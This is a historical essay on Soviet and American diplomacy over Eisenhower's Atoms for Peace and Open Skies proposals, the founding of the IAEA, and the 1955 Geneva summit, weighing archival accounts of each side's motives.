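The Soviet Union replied on 19 January that it would negotiate if the meetings alternated between the agency and a ban. At a conference in Berlin on 30 January, Molotov handed Dulles a draft declaration in which the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and communist China would unconditionally renounce the use of nuclear weapons and call on other countries to join them. Dulles gave copies to the British and French foreign ministers and told them about the talk. Including China created another obstacle, whether or not Molotov intended it, because the United States did not recognise the government in Beijing. Dulles wrote to Molotov in February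 that the United States would not join any conference that treated that government as having a special responsibility for world peace.

### Reactors that also make bomb material

On 19 March the Americans supplied the details that the speech had left out. They described an agency that would receive and allocate nuclear material and spread technical knowledge, and that would have stores, laboratories and training facilities. Molotov answered in Geneva on 27 April with a long aide-mémoire, a written summary of a government's position. He largely ignored these details and attacked the whole idea.

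Most of its text survives in the CIA's *Pravda Article on Atomic Pool Proposal* (1954). The Soviet government argued that states would give the agency only a small part of their material and keep using most of it to make bombs. It said production was growing so quickly that these contributions would not reduce the number of new weapons. They would only appear to do so, and people might then stop pressing for a ban.

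Moscow's other main argument was technical and stronger. Most of the uranium in an ordinary power reactor is of a kind that does not readily split. While the reactor runs, some of that uranium absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which chemists can separate for use in bombs. The Soviet government pointed out that a country could therefore generate electricity and end up with more bomb material than it started with. An agency that spread reactors around the world without limits on the plutonium they produced could speed up the arms race it was supposed to slow.

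Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues had proposed international ownership of the dangerous nuclear plants in 1946 for much the same reason. Eisenhower dropped international ownership but kept the idea of nuclear power stations. His speech did not mention safeguards, which are checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The State Department's historians later maintained that the need for safeguards was "at least implicit" in the speech, but that is a generous reading.

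Dulles discussed the matter with Molotov in Geneva on 1 May and left him an informal paper. In that paper and a longer one of 9 July, the Americans replied that engineers could find ways to guard against diversion of material from power reactors, and that some peaceful uses needed no bomb-grade material. They also told Moscow that it had misunderstood the plan. They said the pool was meant only to start cooperation on peaceful uses, not to control atomic weapons, though such cooperation might improve the atmosphere for harder talks.

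The American answer retreated from the speech, making the plan more honest but less impressive. Eisenhower had presented the pool as part of the search for a solution to the "atomic armaments race" and had claimed that it would begin to shrink the stockpiles. Soviet negotiators held him to that claim and showed fairly easily that the plan would not do this.

*Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published the first open rejection on 29 May. It followed the aide-mémoire closely and called the pool a "new step" towards a more intense arms race. CIA analysts noticed its sharp reaction to the idea that Washington might go ahead "without waiting for anyone". *Pravda* accused American leaders of preparing an international atomic cartel to control research throughout the capitalist world. The analysts sensed that Moscow feared refusal would be a propaganda defeat. They thought the practical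 aim of the Soviet campaign for a ban was to make it politically hard for the United States to use nuclear weapons except in retaliation for an attack by the Soviet bloc.

The United States gave Soviet campaigners new material on 1 March, when it tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, that was over a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Fallout landed on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat about 80 nautical miles away, and one of them died that September. The Soviet aide-mémoire referred to widespread unease about the hydrogen bomb, which Moscow had little need to exaggerate.

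### Soviet scientists and diplomats

Inside the government, Soviet scientists wrote about the danger less confidently than the propagandists did. In the spring of 1954, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb programme, and several colleagues drafted "The Dangers of Atomic War and President Eisenhower's Proposal". They warned that about a hundred hydrogen bombs could make the whole earth uninhabitable. People who believed this had a reason to care about the arms race beyond embarrassing Washington, but that did not make a pool of spare uranium a more useful remedy.

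Soviet scientists also had a professional interest in contact with the West. In July 1954 an expert commission under Kurchatov reported that the Soviet Union had recently fallen seriously behind in some areas of nuclear physics, and it gave the complete lack of contact with foreign scientists as one reason. An international agency would bring conferences, exchanges and visits, which the secrecy of Stalin's last years had made nearly impossible.

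Soviet diplomats were reconsidering the offer at about the same time, in a memorandum that seems to date from the summer of 1954. David Holloway, who used the diplomats' papers in *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, concludes that Moscow came to see the agency as a chance for political influence and scientific collaboration, and did not want the United States to dominate peaceful atomic energy worldwide.

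The Soviet government had correctly argued in its public notes that the pool wouldn't reduce the danger of atomic war. Its officials were now asking what would happen if the agency were created without them.

### Why Moscow came back

Washington had given them good reason to ask. In its July paper, it told Moscow that it considered itself free to go ahead with other countries and that the Soviet Union would always be welcome. At a press conference on 10 August, Dulles described the latest Soviet note as 99 percent negative, according to the newspaper article *Report On Talks With Soviet*. By then the Americans had begun assembling a group of eight, eventually made up of the United States, Britain, Canada, France and the main uranium producers outside the communist countries.

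On 22 September 1954, after nearly five months without a reply to the American paper of 1 May, Gromyko gave Bohlen a new aide-mémoire in Moscow. He repeated the demand for a ban but offered to examine American ideas for preventing diversion. He also listed, for the first time, what the Soviet Union wanted from an agency. No state or group of states should have a privileged position in it. The agency should not use its powers against its members' security. It should report to the UN and refer security questions to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

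Dulles told the General Assembly the next day that the plan could not hurt anyone and that its first stage would not affect Soviet military capability. This is hard to reconcile with his aides' earlier wish for a figure the Soviets would struggle to match. If Dulles meant it, the plan was now safer for the Soviet Union, and *Pravda* had been right that it would do nothing about the bombs. He also announced that the United States would go ahead with the agency, a scientific conference and a reactor school for foreign students.

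Moscow made its most important concession on 29 November, when it stopped requiring a pledge against the use of nuclear weapons before it would negotiate about peaceful uses, though it still wanted one. That autumn it voted for the General Assembly's resolution on Atoms for Peace, which passed unanimously. On 18 July 1955, the opening day of the Geneva summit, it told Washington that it would join talks on the agency and contribute 50 kilograms of fissile material once the two sides had agreed to create it. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima had contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, so the contribution would barely have reduced the Soviet stockpile of some 200 weapons. Krige puts the initial American contribution at 100 kilograms, twice the Soviet figure.

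Moscow at first wanted an agency closer to a clearing house than a bank, with suppliers sending material directly to the countries that requested it. In August 1955 experts from six countries met in Geneva to discuss safeguards. Isidor Rabi, the physicist who led the American delegation, reported that the Soviet experts showed no special enthusiasm for an agency but gave no sign that they would stay out. On 1 October the Soviet government accepted the draft statute as a basis for negotiation. It now supported an agency that would hold material itself and employ inspectors to check how countries used it. The State Department called this an apparently radical change.

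By then the plan was quite different from the one in Eisenhower's speech.

| | The speech of December 1953 | The plan by early 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of material | Continuing contributions from the nuclear powers' stockpiles | Voluntary supplies, with the agency as either store or broker |
| Effect on weapons | Would "begin to diminish" the stockpiles | None claimed |
| Inspection | None mentioned | Inspectors in countries that receive material |
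| Who drafts it | The powers "principally involved", in private | Twelve countries, including India, Brazil and Czechoslovakia |
| Without Moscow | The Soviet Union "must, of course, be one" | The others would go ahead |

The change in inspection probably mattered most for Soviet security. Moscow had resisted foreign inspectors since 1946, but now it proposed a staff of them. These inspectors would visit countries that received the agency's help, and the Soviet Union expected to give help, so its weapons plants and uranium mines would stay closed. Inspection now fell on countries without bombs, some of which resented it. Developing countries feared a world split into atomic "haves" and "have-nots", in the words of the University of Vienna's *The IAEA's Early History*. Moscow saw an opportunity and, after endorsing inspectors in 1955, went on to support India and other developing countries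 in opposing safeguards. It won friends this way and gave up little.

The consequences of refusing had also changed. In December 1953 a Soviet refusal would probably have meant no agency, since Eisenhower had insisted on Soviet participation. A year later it would have meant an American-led agency without the Soviet Union. In the earlier notation, the value of refusing (*R*) and the risks of accepting had both fallen, so the Soviet Union could join without trusting Eisenhower any more than before. It also had an atomic power station to show, and in January 1955 the party's Presidium decided to tell the public about the station's design.

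Changes of leadership don't explain the shift very well. Georgy Malenkov lost the premiership in February 1955, but the Soviet government had dropped its precondition more than two months earlier, and Molotov was foreign minister throughout. A general improvement in relations may have helped. At the scientists' conference in Geneva in August 1955, for example, Soviet and American researchers could talk fairly openly for the first time since the war. The conference also let each side learn how good the other's work was, and Krige points out that American officials had recommended using scientific exchanges to gather intelligence.

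The twelve countries agreed on a draft statute in Washington in April 1956, and the International Atomic Energy Agency was established in 1957. The Wilson Center's *The Cold War, the developing world, and the creation of the IAEA*, an account of Elisabeth Roehrlich's research, describes American-Soviet understanding in the negotiations as "at times strikingly good". The two countries found it much easier to agree on an agency that monitored other countries' reactors than on anything affecting their own weapons.

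### Was Eisenhower sincere?

Historians still argue about Eisenhower's motives. Martin Medhurst, a scholar of political rhetoric, and the historians Ira Chernus and Kenneth Osgood see the speech mainly as part of a Cold War campaign to win over public opinion. Stephen Ambrose, Eisenhower's biographer, and McGeorge Bundy, later President Kennedy's national security adviser, put more weight on Eisenhower's genuine wish to find a way out of the arms race.

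Krige, who draws on Medhurst, calls Atoms for Peace a "polyvalent propaganda exercise" meant to distract attention from the expansion of the American arsenal, which grew from 841 weapons in 1952 to 18,638 in 1960. The memo about X and Jackson's own description of what he was doing support this sceptical view. So does the State Department's internal history. Its list of the purposes the proposal served begins with the appeal to world opinion and the success of the Soviet campaign to ban the bomb, followed by the wish to help other countries.

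However, Krige wrongly presents the speech as an answer to the outcry over the Bravo test, which he dates to March 1953. The test took place in March 1954, three months after the speech. Eisenhower may well have worried about looking like a warmonger in 1953, but not because of Bravo.

Those who think the offer was sincere can point to how Washington behaved in private. It warned Molotov before the speech and then pressed for private talks, partly so that neither side could use them for propaganda. A government that only wanted to publicize a rival's refusal would have had little reason to do that. A week after the speech, Eisenhower said he would keep working for international control even if Moscow turned him down, according to *Atom Secrets Exchange* (1953), a report in the New Zealand newspaper the *Press*. After Moscow refused in the spring of 1954, his officials negotiated for two more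 years and ended up with a real agency.

At a press conference whose text the American Presidency Project has published, Eisenhower complained that people heard the word "atomic" and thought only of weapons and of two nations. Part of his aim was to show every country that the same discovery could improve life for everybody. This message was aimed at public opinion, so it could count as propaganda even though he probably believed it.

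Eisenhower's private papers show more doubt about disarmament itself. In a memorandum to Jackson on 31 December 1953, which the Eisenhower Foundation summarises as *Eisenhower Questions Nuclear Disarmament and Orders Further Study of America's Atomic Strategy* (1953), he wrote that total disarmament was largely unrealistic because it would need stricter inspection than Moscow would ever accept. He also wondered what would happen to the American position if atomic weapons disappeared. But he warned that the American lead should not settle the question by itself, since the weapons might favour whichever country was willing to attack by surprise, and he asked for a meeting to discuss it.

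Sceptics could fairly reply that Eisenhower should have thought this through before he spoke. Three weeks earlier he had told the world that the pool was a first step out of the arms race, and he evidently hadn't settled on the next one. Soviet leaders couldn't read the memorandum, but they could see that the offer included no clear next step.

The offer was almost certainly sincere, in the sense that the United States would carry it out. It did help build the agency and gave it material, in amounts that Krige says eventually rose to 40,000 kilograms. But the promise was easy to make, because keeping it required little sacrifice and brought the United States an advantage. A Soviet demand for contributions in proportion to the two stockpiles, ten American kilograms for each Soviet one, would have been a harder test. Eisenhower had left room for such a demand by making the ratio negotiable,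 but his diary suggests that he was thinking of two or three to one.

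## Open Skies at the Geneva summit of 1955

On 21 July 1955, three days after Moscow agreed to join the talks on an atomic agency, Eisenhower made a second offer at the Geneva summit of American, Soviet, British and French leaders. Under his Open Skies plan, American aircraft would photograph the entire Soviet Union. This would expose the Soviet armed forces far more than Atoms for Peace, under which Moscow would have contributed some uranium without accepting inspection.

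### How the plan took shape

In June 1955 Nelson Rockefeller, a special assistant to Eisenhower, brought experts to the Marine Corps base at Quantico, Virginia, to look for weak points in the communist bloc that American policy could exploit. Walt Rostow, an economic historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired this Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel. The State Department's *Discussions at Washington, New York, and San Francisco on Procedures* lists his letter to Rockefeller among the American papers from the weeks before the summit. According to the State Department's edition of *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference*, the panel called for "free overflights of aircraft" and, in an appendix, for mutual inspection of military installations.

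The panel also made proposals on trade, Asia and the future of eastern Europe, and some in the government objected. Lieutenant Colonel P. J. Corso (1955), in *Report of the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel*, complained that its members did not understand communism. He rejected their premise that Soviet leaders were acting out of fear of American strength. He also rejected their view that arms control needs trust, because he thought nobody could trust communists. But a government that distrusts its rival has all the more reason to want photographs. And if the panel was right about Soviet fear, Moscow had a good reason to refuse to show Americans where its bombers were.

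Dulles objected to how the advice reached Eisenhower. On 11 July Rockefeller finished a booklet for the president called "Psychological Strategy at Geneva". Dulles (1955) wrote in *Memorandum of a Conversation* that he had glanced through it and found many proposals at odds with State Department policy. He told Rockefeller that he did not intend to be secretary of state under a president who took his foreign policy from private advisers. Rockefeller offered to resign if he had no real role. Nothing in Dulles's note suggests that he had a view on overflights themselves.

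Military leaders were more receptive to the idea. Rockefeller discussed it in Paris with Joint Chiefs chairman Admiral Arthur Radford, NATO commander General Alfred Gruenther, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Anderson, and Harold Stassen. They recommended it to Eisenhower in a telegram on 19 July.

Eisenhower explained why he didn't mind Soviet aircraft over American bases at breakfast the next morning with Dulles, the British prime minister Anthony Eden and the foreign secretary Harold Macmillan. In the State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the President’s Breakfast* (1955), he says that the Russians already knew where American installations were, and that he would accept mutual flights because the United States would lose nothing by them. He cited the Smyth report, the official American account of the bomb project, which included a plan of the plutonium works at Hanford.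 He called it a perfect bomber's map. Dulles wondered about flights during war games, and Eisenhower said he would just as soon let the Russians watch.

Eisenhower was probably right but, for the same reason, the Russians would gain little from the flights, while the Americans could learn a great deal.

The decisive meeting took place at Eisenhower's villa at six that evening. Livingston Merchant, the assistant secretary of state for European affairs, arrived as it began, and the State Department's *July 20, 1955* includes his account. Nobody argued against the plan or against announcing it the next day. Those present mostly discussed whether the president should present it on its own or as part of a general speech on disarmament. He chose the general speech but did not yet decide where in it the proposal would go.

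The Americans agreed to keep the plan from the British, the French and most of their own delegation, apart from some hints. Eden had heard Eisenhower say over breakfast that he would accept such flights, but evidently did not expect him to propose them at the conference table. Dulles (1955) reported in *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State* that the proposal had surprised both allies.

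The planners could expect to gain whether Moscow accepted or refused. If it accepted, the United States would get some warning of a surprise attack and a far better view of a secretive country. If it refused, Western diplomats would have a good answer the next time Soviet diplomats asked why the West wouldn't ban the bomb. Macmillan had worried at breakfast that "Ban the Bomb" was doing well with world opinion, and the group agreed that the best reply was to attack the weakness of Soviet inspection plans. The study *Open Skies* adds that Washington meant the proposal as a test of whether Moscow was serious about disarmament. The test was seriously flawed, because a government that wanted disarmament but was afraid to reveal its targets would fail it as surely as one that didn't want disarmament.

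### The afternoon of 21 July

Bulganin, in the chair, spoke first on disarmament. He complained that the Western governments still had not responded to the Soviet proposal of 10 May for reductions in armed forces and a ban on atomic weapons in stages. Moscow had accepted the West's own figures for troop limits, he said: 1 to 1.5 million each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. He suggested that in the meantime the four powers could promise not to be the first to use nuclear weapons.

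Eisenhower said that many past proposals went further than inspectors could check, and admitted that his own experts knew no way to confirm that a country had eliminated its nuclear weapons. Then he turned to the Soviet delegates and told them he had been searching his "heart and mind" for something that would convince everyone of American sincerity.

Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union immediately give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments, from beginning to end". Each would also provide facilities for the other to photograph its territory from the air, take as many pictures as it liked, and bring them home to study. He called the plan only a beginning, but said it would make surprise attack harder and a wider system of inspection and disarmament easier to reach. As he finished, a thunderstorm put out the lights. "Well, I didn't know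 I would put out the lights with that," he said, and the delegates laughed.

In the speech, Eisenhower did not specify the number of flights, how often they would take place or who would be on board. A week later, Stassen told the National Security Council that the blueprints would not include nuclear weapon designs, and Eisenhower said of course they would not.

A more awkward gap was that Eisenhower's offer of blueprints "from one end of our countries to the other" left out the American bases abroad. A Soviet aircraft could have photographed the bombers in Nebraska but not the ones parked much closer to Moscow. The wording also left out Soviet forces in eastern Europe, though these worried Paris more than Washington. In August a task force of American intelligence agencies wrote, in a paper filed with the Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Glossary of Intelligence Terms* (1955), that inspection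 might have to extend beyond the two countries because American security depended on allies and forward bases.

Edgar Faure, the French prime minister, thought that people who heard the speech would agree that disarmament had taken a new course. Eden said the plan would strikingly improve confidence between the two countries, then proposed his own plan for joint inspection of a strip of land on either side of the line between eastern and western Europe. Bulganin said the heads of government had made frank statements that would no doubt help them reach favourable solutions. He suggested that the foreign ministers draft a recommendation to the United Nations.

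Eisenhower later told the National Security Council that Bulganin had indicated the Soviet Union would study the Open Skies proposal. The American telegram on the session is less encouraging, since it shows Bulganin politely closing a discussion of four countries' proposals, apparently without commenting on aerial photography.

### What Khrushchev said, and the "espionage plot"

At the buffet after the session, Eisenhower explained his idea to Khrushchev and Molotov. Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, joined them. The three American accounts of the conversation from the following week differ on an important point.

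| Account | When | Khrushchev's objection to the plan | His view of Eisenhower's motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dulles, telegram to Washington | 21 July | It extended both sides' intelligence work and was no substitute for banning atomic weapons and reducing armaments | Not mentioned |
| Bohlen, memorandum | 21 or 22 July | It would help both intelligence services confirm what they knew in fragments, and would leave armaments as they were | Sincere |
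| Eisenhower, to the National Security Council | 28 July | It was impractical | Primarily a propaganda move |

Bohlen took part in the conversation and wrote it up within a day. He does not list Dulles as a participant, so the telegram was probably second-hand, but it matches Bohlen's account of the intelligence objection. The charge of propaganda appears only in the account Eisenhower gave a week later.

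Eisenhower may have conflated two conversations. He told the council that on 22 July Khrushchev had told a group that included him that some people at conferences always made proposals they knew the other side would reject, just to gain a propaganda advantage. Eisenhower looked him in the eye and said, "Take me up on my proposal." Khrushchev answered that he had not meant the president or his plan. So Khrushchev probably did think the offer was at least partly propaganda, but the objection he made on the first evening, and did not take back, was that the flights would gather intelligence.

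None of the three accounts has Khrushchev calling Open Skies an "espionage plot", though popular histories often do. The phrase probably comes from Eisenhower's version of the buffet conversation in his 1963 memoir, *Mandate for Change*. By then, three years after the Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane, both countries thought differently about aerial photography. The State Department's editors consider the memoir's version much the same as Bohlen's, and in substance it may be, since Khrushchev did say that the flights were a means of collecting intelligence. But "plot" implies bad faith, and in Bohlen's account Khrushchev politely said that he thought the president was sincere.

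Zhukov agreed with Khrushchev "as a military man". Eisenhower, who knew him from the war, said Zhukov would surely have given a great many rubles then for good aerial photographs of enemy positions. Both Soviets said that was true in wartime. Eisenhower replied that in peacetime such knowledge would reassure people against surprise attack. His wartime example was unfortunate, because Zhukov would have wanted the photographs to attack the positions.

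### What the cameras would have found

The Soviet Union may have refused Open Skies to hide its weakness. Nikita Khrushchev's son Sergei (2000) wrote that Western negotiators took the refusal as a sign that the Soviet Union was hiding something terrible, while his father's secret was that there was "nothing to hide". Nikita Khrushchev thought the West might be tempted to attack first if it learned how weak the Soviet Union was.

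Eisenhower gave Khrushchev a yellow brochure about Open Skies, and Khrushchev took it home and showed it to his son. The first photograph, taken from six miles up, showed a whole city. The next ones showed houses, then cars, and finally a man on a lounge chair in a courtyard, reading a newspaper. Khrushchev admired the technology, but according to his son, it also convinced him that he must never let American planes into Soviet skies.

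Sergei Khrushchev wrote forty-five years later and had good reason to present his father as frightened rather than aggressive. But the Soviet bomber force was in fact much weaker than the American one, and photographs of airfields would have let analysts count its planes. The photographs would not have shown how many bombs there were, because bombs could be stored indoors.

The airfields mattered even more as targets. The intelligence task force planned lists of what the United States would need to watch. The first item for an attack on the continental United States from Soviet territory was the bases from which aircraft could launch it. Eisenhower and Twining had put the bombers at those bases first on their own list of targets. Washington could use aerial photographs to see whether Soviet bombers were getting ready, and American crews could use the same photographs to find them.

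The Americans hoped to learn about much more than airfields. Stassen set up eight task forces to design the inspection system, and their subjects included steel, industry and power, communications, and budgets. In September the intelligence task force wrote that analysts were interested in the system because it could lead to "coverage of essential information on Soviet developments and capabilities". Nothing in these papers would have changed the mind of a Soviet official who called the plan an extension of intelligence work.

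Aerial photographs of the far north and Siberia would also have shown the labour camps, where the Soviet Union still held hundreds of thousands of prisoners two years after Stalin's death. This would have embarrassed a government that campaigned abroad for peace and progress. But neither Bohlen nor Dulles records any Soviet delegate alluding to the camps. There is little reason to think that the camps determined the Soviet response, since embarrassment was a smaller danger than an attack on the airfields.

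### The newspapers

Many journalists thought Eisenhower had won, and several openly called it a propaganda victory. Time's *Ike's Proposal*, a collection of press comment, quotes James Reston of the *New York Times*, who wrote that the president had "joined the propaganda parade with a vengeance". Reston said that people generally thought the plan unrealistic, that other Western delegates saw no chance of Moscow accepting it, and that it was illegal under American law. He was most surprised that Eisenhower had apparently not explored it in any detail with the leaders of Congress, who would have to change the law.

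The *Chicago Tribune* was harsher, saying that Eisenhower had put the plan forward "not to be accepted but to be rejected" and had tried to prove Russian insincerity by demonstrating America's own. It also thought that acceptance would be a disaster, because the blueprints would give Soviet planners exactly what they needed for a surprise attack. Khrushchev had much the same fear about an American attack, and had better reason for it.

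Other papers believed Eisenhower was sincere. London's *News Chronicle* said it might have suspected a political manoeuvre from anybody else, but that everyone present had seen a man "truly saying what he deeply felt". It still put the chances of acceptance at almost nil. The *Daily Telegraph* thought the idea had caught the world's imagination but had nothing to do with disarmament, and it preferred Eden's more modest plan. In New Delhi, the *Hindustan Standard* argued that exchanging photographs would do nothing practical for peace until the powers agreed on the main issues of disarmament. This was close to what Khrushchev had said at the buffet.

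### Did Eisenhower mean it?

Osgood takes much the same sceptical view of Open Skies as of Atoms for Peace. Rostow later wrote a book defending the proposal as serious, but he was not neutral, since he had chaired the panel that suggested it.

The sceptics have good evidence from before the speech. The idea came from a panel on Soviet vulnerabilities, and Rockefeller promoted it alongside a booklet on psychological strategy. Washington had warned Molotov before the Atoms for Peace speech, but this time it kept the plan even from its closest allies. That secrecy makes sense if the Americans wanted a dramatic effect, but it was a poor way to start a negotiation on such a sensitive subject. Eisenhower asked for an arrangement "immediately", yet Stassen's task forces were not due to finish designing one until October.

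Most of the evidence that the offer was more than propaganda comes from after the speech, when officials had no public audience. Dulles told the National Security Council on 28 July that the government should not follow up the plan "as if it were a propaganda stunt", and he wanted to send Moscow a note with more details. Charles Wilson, the defense secretary, called it a practical beginning of inspection. The intelligence task force worked on the assumption that the Soviet Union would accept.

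Eisenhower also told the council that he had offered to accept the Soviet inspection plan of 10 May if Moscow accepted his. Khrushchev made no reply and "ran out". Eisenhower thought the Soviet plan impractical because it needed so many inspectors, but he wanted to keep pushing his own even if that meant accepting some of the Soviet proposals. If he had only wanted a refusal, he would have had no reason to consider concessions after getting one.

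Some of what Dulles told the council could support either side. He advised against attacking the Soviets over their refusal for at least a month, which showed restraint but left the Americans free to do so in September. He also reported with some relief that the Americans had kept the Soviet proposal to ban the bomb out of the summit's final instructions without the public noticing, which gave them time to prepare the public for their opposition to it. Open Skies helped with this because it gave the United States a peace proposal of its own. That was a propaganda use of the plan, but it doesn't follow that Eisenhower would have backed out if Khrushchev had accepted.

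It is less certain that Eisenhower could have carried out the plan. William Knowland, the Republican leader in the Senate, imagined hundreds of Soviet planes on "peaceful" reconnaissance all dropping nuclear bombs at once. Dulles answered that the plan might need relatively few aircraft. But if Reston was right about the law, Eisenhower needed Congress, and Knowland was already against him. A Soviet official could have trusted the president completely and still doubted that the United States would keep its side of the bargain.

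### Sincere and still unsafe

Even if Congress had agreed and both governments had kept every term, whether the plan made the Soviet Union safer would have depended on how much warning Soviet flights over the United States provided.

An invented example makes this easier to see. Say that the Soviet Union has 200 bombers, that the Americans know where half of them are, and that a surprise attack destroys nine out of ten bombers at any airfield the Americans know about. Without Open Skies, 10 of the 100 bombers at known airfields survive, along with all 100 at the others, which makes 110. With Open Skies the Americans know every airfield. If the attack still comes as a surprise, only 20 bombers survive. If the Soviet Union gets enough warning for a fraction *w* of its bombers to take off in time, the number that survive is

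200*w* + 20(1 − *w*) = 20 + 180*w*.

This reaches 110 when *w* is one half. The plan leaves the Soviet force better off only if the flights give enough warning to save more than half of it.

Eisenhower's terms would have made that difficult. Soviet crews would have had to take their film home, develop it and study it, and American bombers could have taken off between reconnaissance flights. The photographs might have revealed weeks of preparation for war, but probably not the last few hours. The terms also excluded American bases abroad. The Americans would have faced the same delays, but they could still have used old photographs to locate Soviet airfields, since airfields do not move.

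Eisenhower's sincerity would not have solved this problem. If Khrushchev had changed his mind after a year, he could have closed Soviet airspace again, but he could not have got the pictures back. Eisenhower could have used them in a crisis that neither man foresaw, and so could the next president. Deborah Welch Larson argues in *Anatomy of Mistrust* (1997) that the two powers missed chances for agreement during the Cold War because neither trusted the other. In this case, Khrushchev would have had to trust not only Eisenhower but everyone who might later have the photographs.

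Khrushchev arguably should have accepted anyway. If he thought an American attack very unlikely, he had little to lose by showing the airfields, and he might have gained from it. American analysts were overestimating the Soviet stockpile, and Congress would have had less reason to pay for bombers if the Soviet Union turned out to be weaker than expected. This argument holds only if Soviet weakness would have reassured the Americans rather than tempted them to attack, and Khrushchev, if his son is right, feared it would tempt them.

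Khrushchev's refusal also protected Soviet secrecy less than he knew. The United States was already developing the U-2 spy plane, which first flew over the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956, less than a year after the summit. The Soviet Union did not get the flights over the United States that Open Skies would have allowed in return.

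## How Open Skies failed after 1955 and became a treaty in 1992

Soviet leaders gave no public answer to Open Skies until 4 August 1955, two weeks after the Geneva summit, when Bulganin spoke to the Supreme Soviet, the country's parliament. He said that aerial photography would achieve little because "one can conceal anything" in such vast territories, and that the plan left out forces and bases in other countries.

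*Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) counts this speech as a definitive rejection. But William Frye, who covered the UN for the *Christian Science Monitor*, thought it was mild and left room for bargaining (*Open Skies vs. Closed Doors*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1956). He did notice that its two objections did not fit together well, since pointing cameras at more countries hardly helps if they miss most things.

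Washington addressed the complaint about bases anyway by offering on 7 October to extend the flights to American bases overseas, according to a government chronology in the Eisenhower Library. Four days later Eisenhower wrote to Bulganin that he would also accept the ground inspectors Moscow had proposed in May. The Soviet Union still refused, so the bases were probably not its main objection. Frye thought Moscow refused because the bargain was unequal, since anyone could photograph 99 percent of the United States from a hired private plane, and he was sure the Russians had done so long ago.

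By the autumn, Soviet officials were calling the flights a menace that would help the American air force identify targets. On 10 November, Molotov made an apparent concession, telling the other foreign ministers in Geneva that Moscow would consider aerial photography "at the concluding stage" of reducing armaments and prohibiting atomic weapons. But both governments had admitted that no inspector could confirm that atomic weapons had been eliminated, so neither expected to reach the stage at which Moscow would consider the flights.

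Bulganin declined again in a letter of 1 February 1956, though Frye noticed that he no longer insisted on the final stage. In March, a Soviet plan listed aerial photographs as a possible method of control at "a specified stage", without identifying the stage. In July, Gromyko contradicted that plan, telling the UN Disarmament Commission that "those notorious photo-reconnaissance flights" had nothing to do with disarmament or control.

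Frye thought the tone hardened because Moscow had expected Open Skies to be popular and found that it wasn't. The General Assembly did endorse the plan in December 1955, by 56 votes to 7, but the same resolution also called for whatever disarmament was already feasible. Henry Cabot Lodge, the American representative at the UN, admitted in *Letter From the Representative at the United Nations (Lodge)* that the merit of the president's plan "alone would not have been enough" to win so many votes.

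The Soviet Union also had less to lose by refusing Open Skies than by refusing Atoms for Peace, because the United States could set up an atomic agency without the Soviets but needed their consent for inspection flights over their territory.

### Inspection first or disarmament first

Most of the bargaining took place in a subcommittee of the Disarmament Commission, where the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada had been meeting in private since 1954. Before the summit, the British and French had narrowed the gap between East and West on traditional disarmament, in which countries cut their forces under inspection. When the subcommittee met again on 29 August 1955, Stassen would hardly discuss anything except Eisenhower's plan, which he called the "gateway to disarmament".

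The United States argued that countries keep large forces partly because they fear a surprise attack. If each side could see that the other was not preparing one, it would need fewer weapons, and cuts would be easy to negotiate. Inspectors could not find bombs that a country had already hidden, but they could watch bombers and airfields, which are hard to hide, so it made sense to start there.

Soviet negotiators called this "control without disarmament". In their view, once the Americans had their photographs, they would have what they wanted, while Moscow would have only a promise of later arms cuts. The Soviets had made much the same complaint about the order of steps in 1946.

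Britain and France partly agreed. Disarmament was popular with European voters, and the French Communist Party, which could already win five million votes, would have exploited a plan for inspection without disarmament. Jules Moch, the French delegate, also said the cameras would miss properly camouflaged rocket-launching platforms.

Reactive devaluation can explain why a government dislikes an adversary's proposal, but Britain and France were American allies and made the same criticism. Soviet officials may still have been biased when they refused the plan, but they didn't need bias to find fault with it.

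The US government could have answered everyone by saying what arms cuts would follow the flights, but Frye reports that it did not know. The Pentagon, the State Department and Stassen's office disagreed, and within the Pentagon the Army and the Air Force disagreed about what kind of war to prepare for.

### The ceiling of 1.5 million men

The question of cuts was especially awkward because the ceiling of 1 to 1.5 million men that Bulganin had brought up at Geneva came from a Western proposal of 1952. Frye wrote that Washington had been confident the communists would never agree, and so could take credit for favouring disarmament without risking having to disarm. This is a journalist's judgement, but *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (Evangelista, 1990) cites a memorandum on an American disarmament statement of March 1952 that was in the files of the Psychological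 Strategy Board, which planned propaganda.

On 10 May 1955 the Soviet Union accepted the figure. A Massachusetts Institute of Technology study by Clemens, Griffiths and colleagues dates the change in Soviet arms control policy from September 1954, so the decision was not sudden. Frye thought that Soviet planners had reviewed their forces and decided that manpower mattered less than before. Evangelista thinks the two sides were close to agreeing on the main terms of a treaty at this point.

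The subcommittee adjourned eight days later. At its next session, the United States "placed a reservation" on (that is, shelved) all the positions it had taken before the summit, including the troop ceiling.

The ceiling would have required deep cuts from both countries. The Soviet Union had about 5.7 million men under arms in 1955, by the figures Khrushchev later published, and would have had to send home roughly three-quarters of them. The United States had about 2.8 million and would have lost nearly half. The Soviet Union was the leading power in manpower, and it was offering the larger cut. But this time an equal limit put the United States at a disadvantage, because its soldiers in Germany, unlike the Soviet ones, were an ocean away from home. Frye explained that with 1.5 million men the United States would have had to abandon its overseas bases, or leave them nearly empty, before anyone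 had settled the future of Germany.

They also had a more respectable reason for the reservation. Earlier Western plans had assumed that inspectors would eventually be able to verify the end of nuclear weapons, but by 1955 both sides knew that inspectors couldn't do this, so it was reasonable to reconsider troop levels. However, the West had repeated the 1.5 million figure in 1954, when the problem of hidden bombs was already familiar.

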